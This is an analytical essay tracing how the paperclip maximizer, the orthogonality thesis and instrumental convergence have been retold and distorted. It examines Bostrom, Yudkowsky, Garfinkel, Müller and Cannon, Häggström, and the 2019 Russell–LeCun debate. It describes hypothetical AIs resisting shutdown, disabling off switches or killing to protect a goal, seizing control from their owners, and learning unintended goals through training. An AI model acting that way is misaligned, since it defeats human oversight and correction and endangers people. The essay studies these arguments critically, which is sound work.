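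This is almost the literal-instruction story, and it comes from one of the two people who could be credited with inventing the example. He told it again in an interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), calling it a cartoon that stands for a wider class of failures. In this version, the owner of a paperclip factory is pleased as his AI gets better at running it, until the AI becomes clever enough to find ways of making paperclips that involve taking control away from people.

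Bostrom reused the paperclip example in the factory story to illustrate a different kind of failure, so it would be hard to call the change drift. The 2012 version, with its sand and its digits of pi, also appears in the previous chapter of the same book. But Bostrom did not point out that the new story gives the AI's goal a different origin, and people who remember only the factory have no reason to suspect that there was another version.

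Yudkowsky was also using the example for other purposes. In March 2016, in the exchange that Caplan published, he used it when discussing instrumental convergence, writing that the AI has no hatred for people, but that "you're made out of atoms that it can use". Here he was using the example to explain why an indifferent AI would be dangerous, whether its goal came from an order, a mistake or an accident of training.

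### What the retellings kept

In 2016, The Economist published one of the more careful popular versions, which Innovation Toronto reposted as *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*. The article credits Bostrom, quotes his line about transforming the Earth, and keeps the point of his first paperclip passage by explaining that AIs "need not have human-like motives or psyches".

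The article makes two small changes. Its AI "decides to amass" paperclips, as though it had chosen among several goals, whereas Bostrom's AI simply has the goal. The article also gives "fixating on paperclips" as an example of a mistake an AI might make. It is a mistake by our standards, but Bostrom's argument depends on the point that an AI whose only goal is paperclips makes no mistake in pursuing them.

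The Economist's writer may also have used LessWrong's entry as a source. Bostrom's AI manufactures paperclips, and his 2003 paper does not connect that goal with self-improvement. The Economist's AI acquires paperclips and improves itself to find new ways of getting them. The AI in the LessWrong entry collects paperclips, might buy them, and makes itself more intelligent in order to get more. The resemblance shows how a retelling that credits one author can contain material from another, though it doesn't prove that the writer borrowed from LessWrong.

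Other writers focus on the programmers. An article hosted by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk attributes the disaster to "bad programming", which is close to Bostrom's "big mistake". Häggström, who defended the argument against criticism from Müller and Cannon, writes of an AI "programmed with the goal" of making paperclips. That phrase could describe an error, but most readers will picture a programmer who chose the goal deliberately.

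The LessWrong entry encourages the same reading. It describes the example as showing how an AI "designed competently and without malice" could destroy humanity, whereas in Bostrom's paper the designers had blundered. If competent designers produced a paperclip maximizer, a reader is likely to suppose that they wanted paperclips. Yet according to the entry's next paragraph, people chose paperclips for the example because such a goal is very unlikely to be implemented.

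The table applies the five questions for comparing two versions to four of these texts.

| | Bostrom, 2003 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | The Economist, 2016, reposted by Innovation Toronto | The older entry on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | A superintelligence | An AI that runs a factory | An AI that improves itself | A general AI that becomes far more intelligent than people |
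| How certain? | "Could result" | Told as a story, without "could" | Told as a story, after "imagine" | "Could" destroy humanity |
| Under what conditions? | Programmers make a big mistake | Someone gives the AI an open-ended goal | The AI "decides" on its goal | The AI has an almost worthless goal and undergoes an intelligence explosion |
| How does the harm come about? | The AI pursues a goal that nobody wanted | The AI pursues a wanted goal far too far | The AI pursues a non-human goal and resists interference | The AI uses up resources that people need to survive |
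| Possibility, test or event? | Possibility | Possibility | Thought experiment | Thought experiment |

All four texts present the disaster as imaginary. They differ most in where the AI's goal comes from: a blunder, an order, the AI's own decision or no stated source.

### Yudkowsky's complaints

In December 2018, Yudkowsky tweeted that the example was originally about "utter alignment failure", which leaves a superintelligence with a utility function that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". In his account, the AI gets the most utility per gram of matter from tiny molecular structures that only happen to be shaped like paperclips.

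He has also described the intended lesson as the danger of "turning the future over to just any superintelligence". The future that best satisfies such an AI's goals might be one we would consider nearly worthless "even from the most cosmopolitan standpoint", that is, even if we did not insist that future beings resemble us. He contrasted this with a widespread misunderstanding in which the first general AI appears in a paperclip factory and mechanically carries out its orders, so that "it does what the humans had in mind, but too much of it".

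In October 2022 he complained again on Twitter, this time referring to inner alignment, which is about the goal that training actually produces. He called the literal version "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and its lesson "false and not valuable". Some readers who had learned about AI risk through the paperclip example were baffled. One wondered why he had let a popular misreading stand for years if he thought it did so much damage.

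His two accounts are compatible, because training could produce a goal that nobody intended and the AI could then fill the future with worthless objects. But their lessons differ, and the texts from 2003 support one much better than the other.

Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians list fits the lesson about a worthless future well. He was disturbed that the AIs he had in mind would have nothing of value except intelligence, which is close to his remark about the cosmopolitan standpoint. He doesn't mention training in the quoted passage, or a gap between the goal the designers specified and the one the AI acquired.

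Bostrom's paper fits inner misalignment even less well. According to its abstract, it is "up to the designers of the superintelligence to specify its original motivations". Bostrom also recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Such an AI has the goal its programmers write down, so a "big mistake in designing its goal system" sounds most like writing down the wrong one. But the phrase could also cover a design that did not work as the programmers expected. The paper dates from 2003, and researchers did not adopt the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment until about 2019.

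The 2018 tweet falls somewhere in between. Nobody ordered a goal that seems "randomly-rolled", but "utter alignment failure" could cover any kind of failure. Claude's report nevertheless lists this tweet in its timeline as the one in which Yudkowsky clarified that he meant inner alignment. The words it quotes from the tweet do not include that term, so the report introduced a small change to the example whose history it was researching.

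Yudkowsky wrote about unintended goals from training long before 2018, but with a different example. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building what those machines learned into more powerful ones as their values. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such values might fill space with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He had already used this case in his 2006 draft, where he classed it as a technical rather than a philosophical failure.

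The microscopic objects in this example resemble those in the 2018 tweet more closely than anything in the 2003 message, which mentions only the manufacture of paperclips. Yudkowsky may have merged two of his examples in memory. Or he may remember correctly. He offered $200 for a message that he describes as being about "losing control of an AI's utility function", and finding it would support his account.

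When editors renamed the example the "squiggle maximizer" in its LessWrong entry, they added a historical note that presented inner misalignment as the originally intended lesson. A later edit changed this to "Yudkowsky has since stated" that it was, and the known evidence supports only that weaker claim.

His complaint about the factory has a different weakness. Anyone who took the story from *Superintelligence* reported Bostrom correctly, so "misunderstanding" is the wrong word. Several people on the forum have also argued that the literal story is now a separate idea, and that people may use an example to mean something other than what it first meant. That seems right, as long as they do not credit the literal story to Yudkowsky's message or to Bostrom's 2003 paper.

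### Why the origin of the goal matters

A listener who hears the literal story will look for a better instruction, such as asking for fewer paperclips or adding that the AI must not harm anyone. Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips shows that limiting the number may not be enough, but the listener is still trying to fix the wording of the goal. A sceptic can also reply that no sensible company would give a powerful AI such an order, which is a fair answer to the literal story.

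If training produced the goal, rewording the instruction would not remove it. The smiling faces show how this could happen. Trainers give a system photographs labelled as smiling or not smiling, and it learns a rule that separates the two groups. Many rules would work equally well. One might track happy people, and another might track a certain curved shape. As long as the system sees only ordinary photographs, the trainers cannot tell which rule it has learned. The two rules lead to different results later, when a far more powerful system can make objects that never appeared in training, such as smiley faces the size of molecules. Stating more clearly that they wanted happiness would not have helped the trainers, because the system learned its rule from the photographs.

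Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any person does, and that such pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that a computer can easily tell two photographs apart by checking whether their pixels match, but that sorting new photographs as its trainers intended is a different problem. A superintelligence could see that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person and still have a goal that the smiley face satisfies. More varied training examples, tests in unusual situations and methods for inspecting what a system has learned might help. A sceptic would also need a different reply, perhaps that training usually produces goals close enough to the intended ones.

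The line between these cases is not always clear. If the trainers had included pictures of fake smiles labelled "not smiling", one could describe this as correcting either the goal they specified or what the system learned from it. But the trouble does not come from a foolish order under either description.

### What the literal story still teaches

Defenders of the literal story point out that it illustrates a real problem, the over-optimization of an imperfect goal. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A factory owner wants profit, not as many paperclips as possible, and uses the number of paperclips as a convenient stand-in for it.

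Suppose that the true value of making N million paperclips is

V = N − N²/2.

These numbers are invented, but they show why the problem can stay hidden. Value rises until the factory has made one million paperclips and then falls. An AI that can make only half a million will seem to have the right goal, because every extra paperclip adds value. At two million the value is back to zero, and at three million it is −1.5. The same instruction becomes harmful only when the AI is capable enough to carry it out on a larger scale.

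This lesson applies even if the AI does not obey orders mechanically, such as when designers express a goal as a reward. Quanta Magazine describes a robot vacuum cleaner given a goal this way that learned to drive backwards. Yudkowsky's verdict of "false and not valuable" is reasonable if the lesson is that AIs carry out orders mechanically, but too harsh if the lesson is that an imperfect goal gets more dangerous as the system pursuing it gets more capable.

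The defence supports the general problem better than it supports the paperclip example. Designers are more likely to give an AI a poor stand-in for something they care about, such as human happiness, than to ask it for unlimited paperclips. The older LessWrong entry describes an AI that pursues smiles as a stand-in for happiness. People who hear only about paperclips may be right that nobody would build such an AI, but wrongly conclude from this that there is nothing to worry about.

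One suggestion from the forum is to explain the idea with several different objects, so that listeners could work out what the examples had in common and a misunderstanding of one would not carry over to the others. Bostrom did something like this in 2012, but the grains of sand and the digits of pi never became nearly as famous as the paperclips. Paperclips are the only one of his three goals that a factory might order, which may be partly why people retell that example as a story about an instruction taken literally.

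## The orthogonality thesis: from "possible" to "likely"

In 2012 Bostrom used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still want something worthless. He stated the thesis in two sentences. The first is "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, as on a graph, and each point on this graph is a possible agent, placed according to how intelligent it is and what it wants. The second sentence restates the thesis without the image of axes and adds the qualifiers "more or less" and "in principle".

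Some supporters now use "orthogonality thesis" for a much stronger claim, that the goals of the AI systems people actually build will be almost unrelated to human goals. Some critics attack this stronger claim and believe they have refuted Bostrom's claim.

### What the 2012 statement rules out

By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He allowed for "some weak constraints" on combinations of intelligence and goals. For example, a simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he added that the thesis does not imply that people could easily give a superintelligent agent whatever goal they chose, even if they knew how to make it intelligent.

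The thesis rules out the view that a sufficiently intelligent system must become good. The usual argument for that view is that such a system would work out what is right, and that this knowledge would motivate it to act accordingly. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, and if so, knowing what is right would not be enough. But Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he argued that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming moral beliefs.

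Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but pointed out that the man could still be an excellent planner, who might be very good at moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

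Bostrom also denied that the thesis makes an AI's goals unpredictable. He wrote that if the designers are competent, we can expect the AI to pursue the goal they chose, and that a detailed software copy of a person's brain might keep that person's motives. Neither prediction would make sense if the goals of real AI systems bore no relation to human ones.

### Three claims under one name

Bostrom's statement is the possibility claim: a mind with almost any combination of intelligence and goal could exist.

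The entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, which Yudkowsky and others edited, adds a "strong form", the equal-difficulty claim. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. The entry concludes that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as we would, and that its mind need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient". This would be false if, for example, a mind could go on wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it worse at planning.

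In an earlier version of the entry, the strong form was that there is no extra difficulty "in creating" an agent with a given goal. The editors replaced this with "in the existence of" such an agent, which makes the claim about the agent itself. The old wording sounds like a claim about what engineers can build. That is a different claim, because a mind that wants paperclips might be quite simple and still be hard to produce with the methods engineers have. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who defended the thesis at length, did argue that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any goal.

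The third claim, the independence claim, is that you can't infer what an AI wants from how intelligent it is, and that the goals of real systems will be statistically unrelated to ours. If only a tiny fraction of possible goals is compatible with human survival, an effectively random goal will almost certainly be dangerous. Bostrom's statement does not imply this, and the entry says that the thesis has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maker or a nice AI.

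| Claim | What it contributes to the argument about AI risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Nobody can assume that a superintelligent AI will be good | A proof that every sufficiently intelligent mind must adopt good goals |
| Equal difficulty | An AI with a worthless goal could be as capable as any other | Evidence that worthless goals make a mind less capable, or that engineers would struggle to produce them |
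| Independence | An AI will probably have a dangerous goal | Evidence that the way people build AI favours goals like ours |

The possibility claim is enough to support the step in the classic argument where the goals of a very capable system "could" differ from human goals. To conclude that such a system could do catastrophic harm, one must also assume that a bad goal would not make it too incompetent to be dangerous. A modest version of the equal-difficulty claim is enough for this, since the AI has to be very capable but need not be as capable as a well-meaning one. Only someone who concludes that catastrophe is likely needs the independence claim, or some other reason to expect that real systems will end up with bad goals.

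According to the entry, the thesis matters because it supports two further propositions. The first is that people can build a nice AI. The second is that they can try and fail, and the AI will not then decide to be nice on its own. Anyone who cites the thesis only as a warning leaves out the first proposition.

### How supporters moved from one claim to another

The Effective Altruism Forum post that objected to the phrase "cannot rely on" mainly criticizes supporters who treat the possibility of combining any level of intelligence with any goal as if it showed that the two are independent. Its author had expressed doubts about AI risk in conversation, and several people had replied by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about orthogonal axes. That line could answer someone who thinks a superintelligent AI is certain to be good, but not someone who thinks it probably will be.

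The post also gives published examples. A paper comparing ways to prepare for global catastrophes says that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom's 2012 paper. This is a clear case of drift, because Bostrom's paper says that designers' intentions can help us predict an AI's goals. A less clear example comes from *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill describes a scenario where a single AI far surpasses humanity and "almost certainly" has different aims. The quoted passage does not appeal to the orthogonality thesis, so MacAskill may have had other reasons for this claim.

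The author thinks the word "orthogonal" encourages the shift from "possible" to "likely". On a question-and-answer site for statistics, the most popular answers explained it as "not correlated". Bostrom's metaphor does not require that meaning. A chart of people's heights and weights also has perpendicular axes, but the points on it slope upwards because taller people tend to weigh more. The axes leave room for any combination of height and weight, whether or not it occurs in people.

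Supporters have not always distinguished the two claims. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a version of Armstrong's defence, explains "orthogonal" as "varying independently of each other, to some extent". Armstrong was more cautious than that wording suggests. In a draft, he wrote that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot. He also said he would not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely, only that highly intelligent agents with any given goal can exist.

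To find out how common the confusion was, the post's author ran two small polls. In the first, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the second, which was reworded, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, but voters could see an earlier comment calling the statistical reading false. Some voters in the first poll may also have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither intelligence nor goals logically implies the other. The polls settled little, and the author's guess was that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis held the independence reading.

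One commenter replied that the thesis is only one part of the case for worrying about AI, and named several writers who also rely on instrumental convergence, Goodhart's law or goals that arise in training. The commenter is right about those writers, but another reader admitted that, until reading the post, they had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers worry.

In the same discussion, a shortened quotation changed an argument in a small way. A critic quoted the four numbered points that Yudkowsky had sent to Caplan, and objected that they show only that AI might be misaligned, not that aligning it would be hard. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence, which the critic had not seen, begins "But there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve".

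Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* comes closer than his paper to moving from "possible" to "likely". He wrote that building an AI that values only the digits of pi is "no less possible" than building a benevolent one, "and in fact technically a lot easier". He then suggested that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence might have "some such random or reductionistic final goal". A critic on LessWrong called these chapters a "possibility-therefore-probability fallacy". But the forecast depends on a separate engineering premise, that the AI with the simpler goal is easier to build. A defender who made this point thought the premise was wrong. Readers can easily miss the premise because it takes up half a sentence in a passage that begins with the orthogonality thesis.

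### Garfinkel's criticism of the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted the thesis but found the classic arguments weak. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he rejected the common objection that a really smart AI would know the right thing to do. He gave two of the readings when he explained the thesis, saying first that two orthogonal things are "basically completely independent", and then that it is possible "in principle" to build a system that pursues almost any goal.

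One of his objections is to predicting what a technology will be like by counting its possible designs. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he said, but nobody should expect to fly with open windows. A plane with 50 windows has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of open and closed windows, or about a quadrillion, and engineers reliably choose the only one in which they are all shut.

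A formula shows what the counting argument leaves out. Let h be the share of possible AI designs that are harmful, and let w be the number of times likelier developers are to end up with any given harmless design than with any given harmful one. The probability that they end up with a harmful design is

P = h / (h + (1 − h) × w).

Suppose that 999,999 designs in every million are harmful. If developers choose blindly, w is 1 and P is 99.9999%. If w is 100 million, P falls to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how strongly P depends on w. Bostrom's thesis implies only that h is greater than zero, whereas the independence claim amounts to assuming that w is 1. Garfinkel argues that w could be very large. But developers can only favour designs that look harmless to them, so a harmful design that behaves well in every test gets the same advantage as a harmless one.

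Garfinkel also objected to the idea that researchers will first make AI extremely intelligent and then have to find the right goal for it before some deadline. He argued that an AI's intelligence and goals develop together in practice. He gave the example of a house-cleaning robot whose designers reward it for removing dust. It might throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would sell such a robot, so its makers would have to find a better way to convey what they want before they had a useful product.

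He acknowledged that this doesn't remove the danger. An AI that plans cities might follow its designers' intentions closely enough to seem useful while pursuing something slightly different, and its mistakes would be much harder to notice than a torn cushion. A reckless developer might also continue with a system that everyone else would abandon. So the example is better evidence about obvious faults in ordinary products than about subtle faults in very powerful systems.

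Garfinkel later clarified on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thought the orthogonality and convergence theses, as people usually formulate them, were far from sufficient to establish a high risk, not that they were wrong. Many people had presented them as nearly sufficient. The person he was answering agreed that the argument needs further premises, but compared the early version to the first sketch of a new scientific field, which later researchers fill in. They differed mainly over how much the early sketch should count against the field.

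### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) objected instead that the classic argument is invalid even if each premise is true, because its premises use "intelligence" in two senses. An AI would need general intelligence to escape human control, and that includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which doesn't include this ability. They compared instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out an order, and general intelligence to a general who decides that a battle is no longer worth winning.

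Müller and Cannon imagined a superintelligent AI whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that controlling the world would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon asked why an AI that can reason about so much outside the game would not also question its goal.

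Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go player could think about promises, but it needs a standard to conclude that keeping one is "better". Its only standard is the number of games it wins, and by that standard keeping a promise is not better. It would judge a change of goal the same way. If it considered caring about people instead of Go, it would predict fewer wins and usually decide against the change. Häggström allowed for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to make things much worse by the Go player's own standard unless the Go player adopts a new goal.

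He also noted that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, sufficiently intelligent agents can discover them, and discovering them compels those agents to act on them. He called this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubted that all three parts are true but did not claim to have disproved them, and he admitted that part of his own argument was slightly circular because it assumed that stable final goals are possible.

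He concluded only that the risk is greater than zero, since the Tall Order might be false. Häggström's personal estimate was around 10% over the next hundred years, but he based that on arguments in a separate book.

Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom's two sentences in full, and read "more or less" as an exception for paradoxical goals, such as goals that would reduce the agent's intelligence, rather than for unethical ones. That reading fits Bostrom's examples, so their shorter premise, which omits "more or less", is not a careless misreading. But they also take the thesis to mean that "any goal is as good as any other", and say that it denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom claimed neither. He left open whether objective moral facts exist, and he described agents that would deliberately change their final goals, for instance so that others would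 trust them to keep an agreement.

Their main evidence is that people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. That some intelligent agents do this does not rule out others that don't, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that such agents be possible. Their better point is that Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence as covering "virtually all domains of interest," which presumably include ethics. But an AI could meet that definition by reasoning brilliantly about ethics without caring about it, and an AI that did not meet it might still be powerful enough to escape control.

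Häggström has the stronger argument on this point, though he engages less with Bostrom's wording than Müller and Cannon do. He works with their shorter premise and argues that all intelligence may be instrumental. He did not need that claim, because Bostrom had already suggested that an agent could be superb at reaching its goals but lack another faculty it would need to grasp moral facts fully.

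Müller and Cannon's other premise, that superintelligent AI "would be out of human control", is also stronger than many defenders of the argument would accept. When a reader on LessWrong suggested "could" instead of "would", the reply on the paper's behalf was that Müller and Cannon had meant definite loss of control, and that the argument perhaps did not require it.

### Would a very intelligent system discover morality?

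Other critics accept that the question is about motivation and argue that intelligence would supply the right kind. One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes Bostrom's two sentences accurately, then argues that an AI vastly more intelligent than any human would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It puts the chance that the thesis is true at about 50%. Showing that every sufficiently intelligent mind would have to reach this conclusion and act on it would refute the possibility claim, but that is Häggström's Tall Order again. The essay also says that what matters is whether an AI would reach the conclusion as people developed it, not whether we can imagine one that doesn't. Evidence that such an AI would probably become moral bears on real systems, but is compatible with Bostrom's thesis.

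A commenter who also believed in objective moral truths defended the thesis against the essay. The commenter argued that reasoning makes a set of beliefs more coherent, but someone who starts from strange values may end up with strange values that are perfectly coherent. The essayist replied that reasoning can also reveal new truths. Their disagreement about what reasoning can achieve bears on the possibility claim.

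The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more careful to specify that he rejects the "practical version" of the thesis. He finds it hard to believe that an AI could master moral philosophy and never use it to question its goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible", he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." Reporting that Aaronson rejects the orthogonality thesis would be accurate in his sense of the term, but it would mislead readers who understand the thesis in Bostrom's sense, as a claim only about what is possible.

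The essay also points out that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could discuss morality as coherently as other subjects. This does not affect the possibility claim, because a system can give sensible answers about ethics without having ethical goals, just as an atheist can explain what a religion requires. It has some bearing on the other two claims, since good goals may be easier to instil than strange ones if developers can train systems on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong. But a sensible answer is weak evidence of what a system would do with more power.

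The LessWrong critic of *Superintelligence* developed this point into an objection to the equal-difficulty claim. The critic argued that knowledge and skills are not neutral between goals, because an AI learns from data and there is much more data for some goals than for others. The defender agreed that current methods make some goals harder to instil than others, but thought the strong form was about whether an AI could try to pursue a goal, not how competently it would do so. This reading is weaker than the strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, according to which an agent that wants paperclips could be at least as good at making them as someone paid by aliens to make them.

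## Instrumental convergence: from useful means to a desire to dominate

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals would give an AI a reason to gather resources and stay switched on. This would let people partly predict what an AI would do, even if it could have almost any final goal. Supporters sometimes retell the idea as a forecast that any AI will seize power, and critics sometimes retell it as a belief that AI will have a human urge to dominate.

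### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

Omohundro claimed in 2008 that AI systems would have "drives" to improve themselves, stop others from changing their goals, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He limited the claim to sufficiently advanced systems whose drives nobody had explicitly counteracted.

Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their goals, but allowed for exceptions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he described three. A system might have an odd goal that refers to the goal itself, delete parts of its goal to save memory, or adopt a taste for revenge to deter attackers. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website Self-Aware Systems, he added that a system that had become very poor might accept payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals.

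Bostrom was more cautious in 2012. He argued that certain means are useful for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concluded only that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

The rest of his paper explains these limits. An agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future, and software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any one copy. For an agent without cheap technology, extra resources may not be worth the effort of acquiring them, and if an agent arrives late, its rivals may already own everything. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognise what would be useful to them, so Bostrom concentrated on superintelligence. Even for a superintelligent agent, he thought we could predict which means it would pursue but not its particular actions.

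His abstract is less careful. In it, he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals", so someone who read only the abstract could correctly quote him as writing "will" instead of "likely".

### From "useful" to "at any cost"

The example of the coffee-fetching robot shows how much has to be true before the robot will take a useful action. The numbers here are invented.

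1. The robot scores one point if the coffee arrives and nothing if it doesn't.
2. It estimates a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so its expected score is 0.99.
3. If it could disable the off switch without any risk, its expected score would rise to 1, so disabling the switch would be useful.
4. But suppose there is a 5% chance that an engineer would notice and take the robot away. Its expected score would then be 0.95, and it would do better to leave the switch alone.

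Let p be the chance that someone switches the robot off, r the chance that tampering with the switch backfires, and c any penalty for tampering that the designers have included in its goal. The robot expects to score 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − r − c if it disables it. It therefore disables the switch only if

p > r + c.

Staying switched on is useful to the robot whenever p is greater than zero, but predicting that it will fight to stay on also requires knowing r and c.

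"At any cost" can mean that the robot ignores harm to other people, or that it ignores threats to its own goal. The robot will ignore harm to other people if its designers forgot to include a penalty for it. Omohundro made this point in his talk when he said that an AI seeking resources would not particularly care whom it hurt. But a large enough risk of losing the coffee will stop the robot, so the second meaning is false. People who retell the argument often move from the first meaning to the second.

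### How supporters made the claim stronger

EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Basic AI drive* defines a basic AI drive as a tendency that "virtually any AI system" is expected to have unless its designers counteract it. The definition cites Omohundro and keeps his exception for drives that are counteracted, but drops his condition that the system be "sufficiently advanced". One version of the entry also calls the drive a "goal". LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* is more careful about exceptions, and mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

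News reports went further. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) reproduces a passage in which Omohundro considers a chess robot that someone wants to unplug. If the robot believes the person will keep trying, he wrote, it will be motivated to develop the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist". The journalist concludes that robots become more likely to "fight you to the death" as they become more logical. Most of the menace was already in Omohundro's sentence, but the journalist's conclusion drops his "if", and the headline turns a thought experiment about one robot into a forecast of an uprising.

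The computer scientist Stuart Russell strengthened the claim within a few lines of an interview with Vanity Fair. He said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, which is broader than Bostrom's "wide range" of goals. He then said that if you threaten a robot on its way to get coffee, "it's going to kill you", because it has to counter any risk to the coffee. This goes from saying that the machine has a reason to preserve itself to predicting that it will kill, and it assumes that killing someone would not itself put the coffee at risk.

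### How critics made it about human urges

Russell was responding to Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, who had told the BBC that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power and self-preservation. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He traced the fear of AI partly to a "Nietzschean will to power", and objected that no law of complex systems requires intelligent agents to become "ruthless conquistadors". He argued that evolution gave people a wish to dominate their rivals, but that a designed system need not have one.

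Bostrom had denied the same thing. He warned against attributing human motives to machines and said there was no ground for expecting "human-like drives and passions" in them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" for the same reason. People have good reasons to file a tax return, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Pinker also wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom agree that intelligence alone does not produce a desire for power. Bostrom also claims that an agent that wants something quite different may still find power useful.

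Omohundro compared AI with people before the critics did. In his 2008 talk, he said that some features of advanced AI would be "analogous to human drives" and that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He was describing the robot's behavior, but an audience could easily think he was also describing its feelings.

### The exchange of September 2019

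In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with "the drive to achieve dominance". In their view, intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, but it doesn't create the wish to dominate any more than horns do. Female elephants, for example, are clever but cooperate and have no clear hierarchy. AI did not evolve, so it did not need a survival instinct, and its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

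The article mentions the idea that a sufficiently intelligent computer "will do whatever it must to survive", but treats it as a convention of science fiction. It doesn't discuss the argument that survival would be useful for reaching other goals.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several well-known researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. A commenter, Elliot Olds, was the first to raise the missing argument. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down "unless we do something special to counteract this", a condition Omohundro had also included.

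Russell then made the point with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions lead with certain probabilities to new situations, some of which earn a reward. In his model, the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the agent will "necessarily press that button as part of the optimal solution", although it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

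This is correct, because in Russell's model r and c are both zero and any p above zero is enough. Zador asked why anyone would think killing people would be optimal outside the model. A robot with limited powers would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people. An all-powerful robot would have other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he had only said what was optimal in his model.

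Zador was arguing that r would be large, which does not contradict Russell's result about a model where r is zero. But Russell could make a better argument from Zador's force field than from the lethal button. The force field might injure nobody, but it would prevent people from switching the robot off if something else went wrong. Russell pointed out that this is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

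LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where designers clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it a bad objective with no safeguards. Worrying about that, he wrote, was like warning that cars without brakes would kill people. He expected designers to include safeguards from the start. If they overlooked something, they could add a new term to the objective later, and if that failed, they could attack the machine physically or build a second machine solely to neutralise it.

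He also argued that the robot's "self-preservation instinct" would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. This agrees with Bostrom, who argued that an agent has reason to survive when its goals extend into the future. His argument holds for a single errand, provided the robot doesn't go on checking that the coffee arrived, but not for the stock-market AI, which can always make more money.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do, since orangutans and other non-social animals don't try to dominate one another. Orangutans are weak evidence for this, because an animal that lives alone may have little to gain from dominating others and could get hurt trying. Instrumental reasoning would therefore not predict domination either.

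### What they really disagreed about

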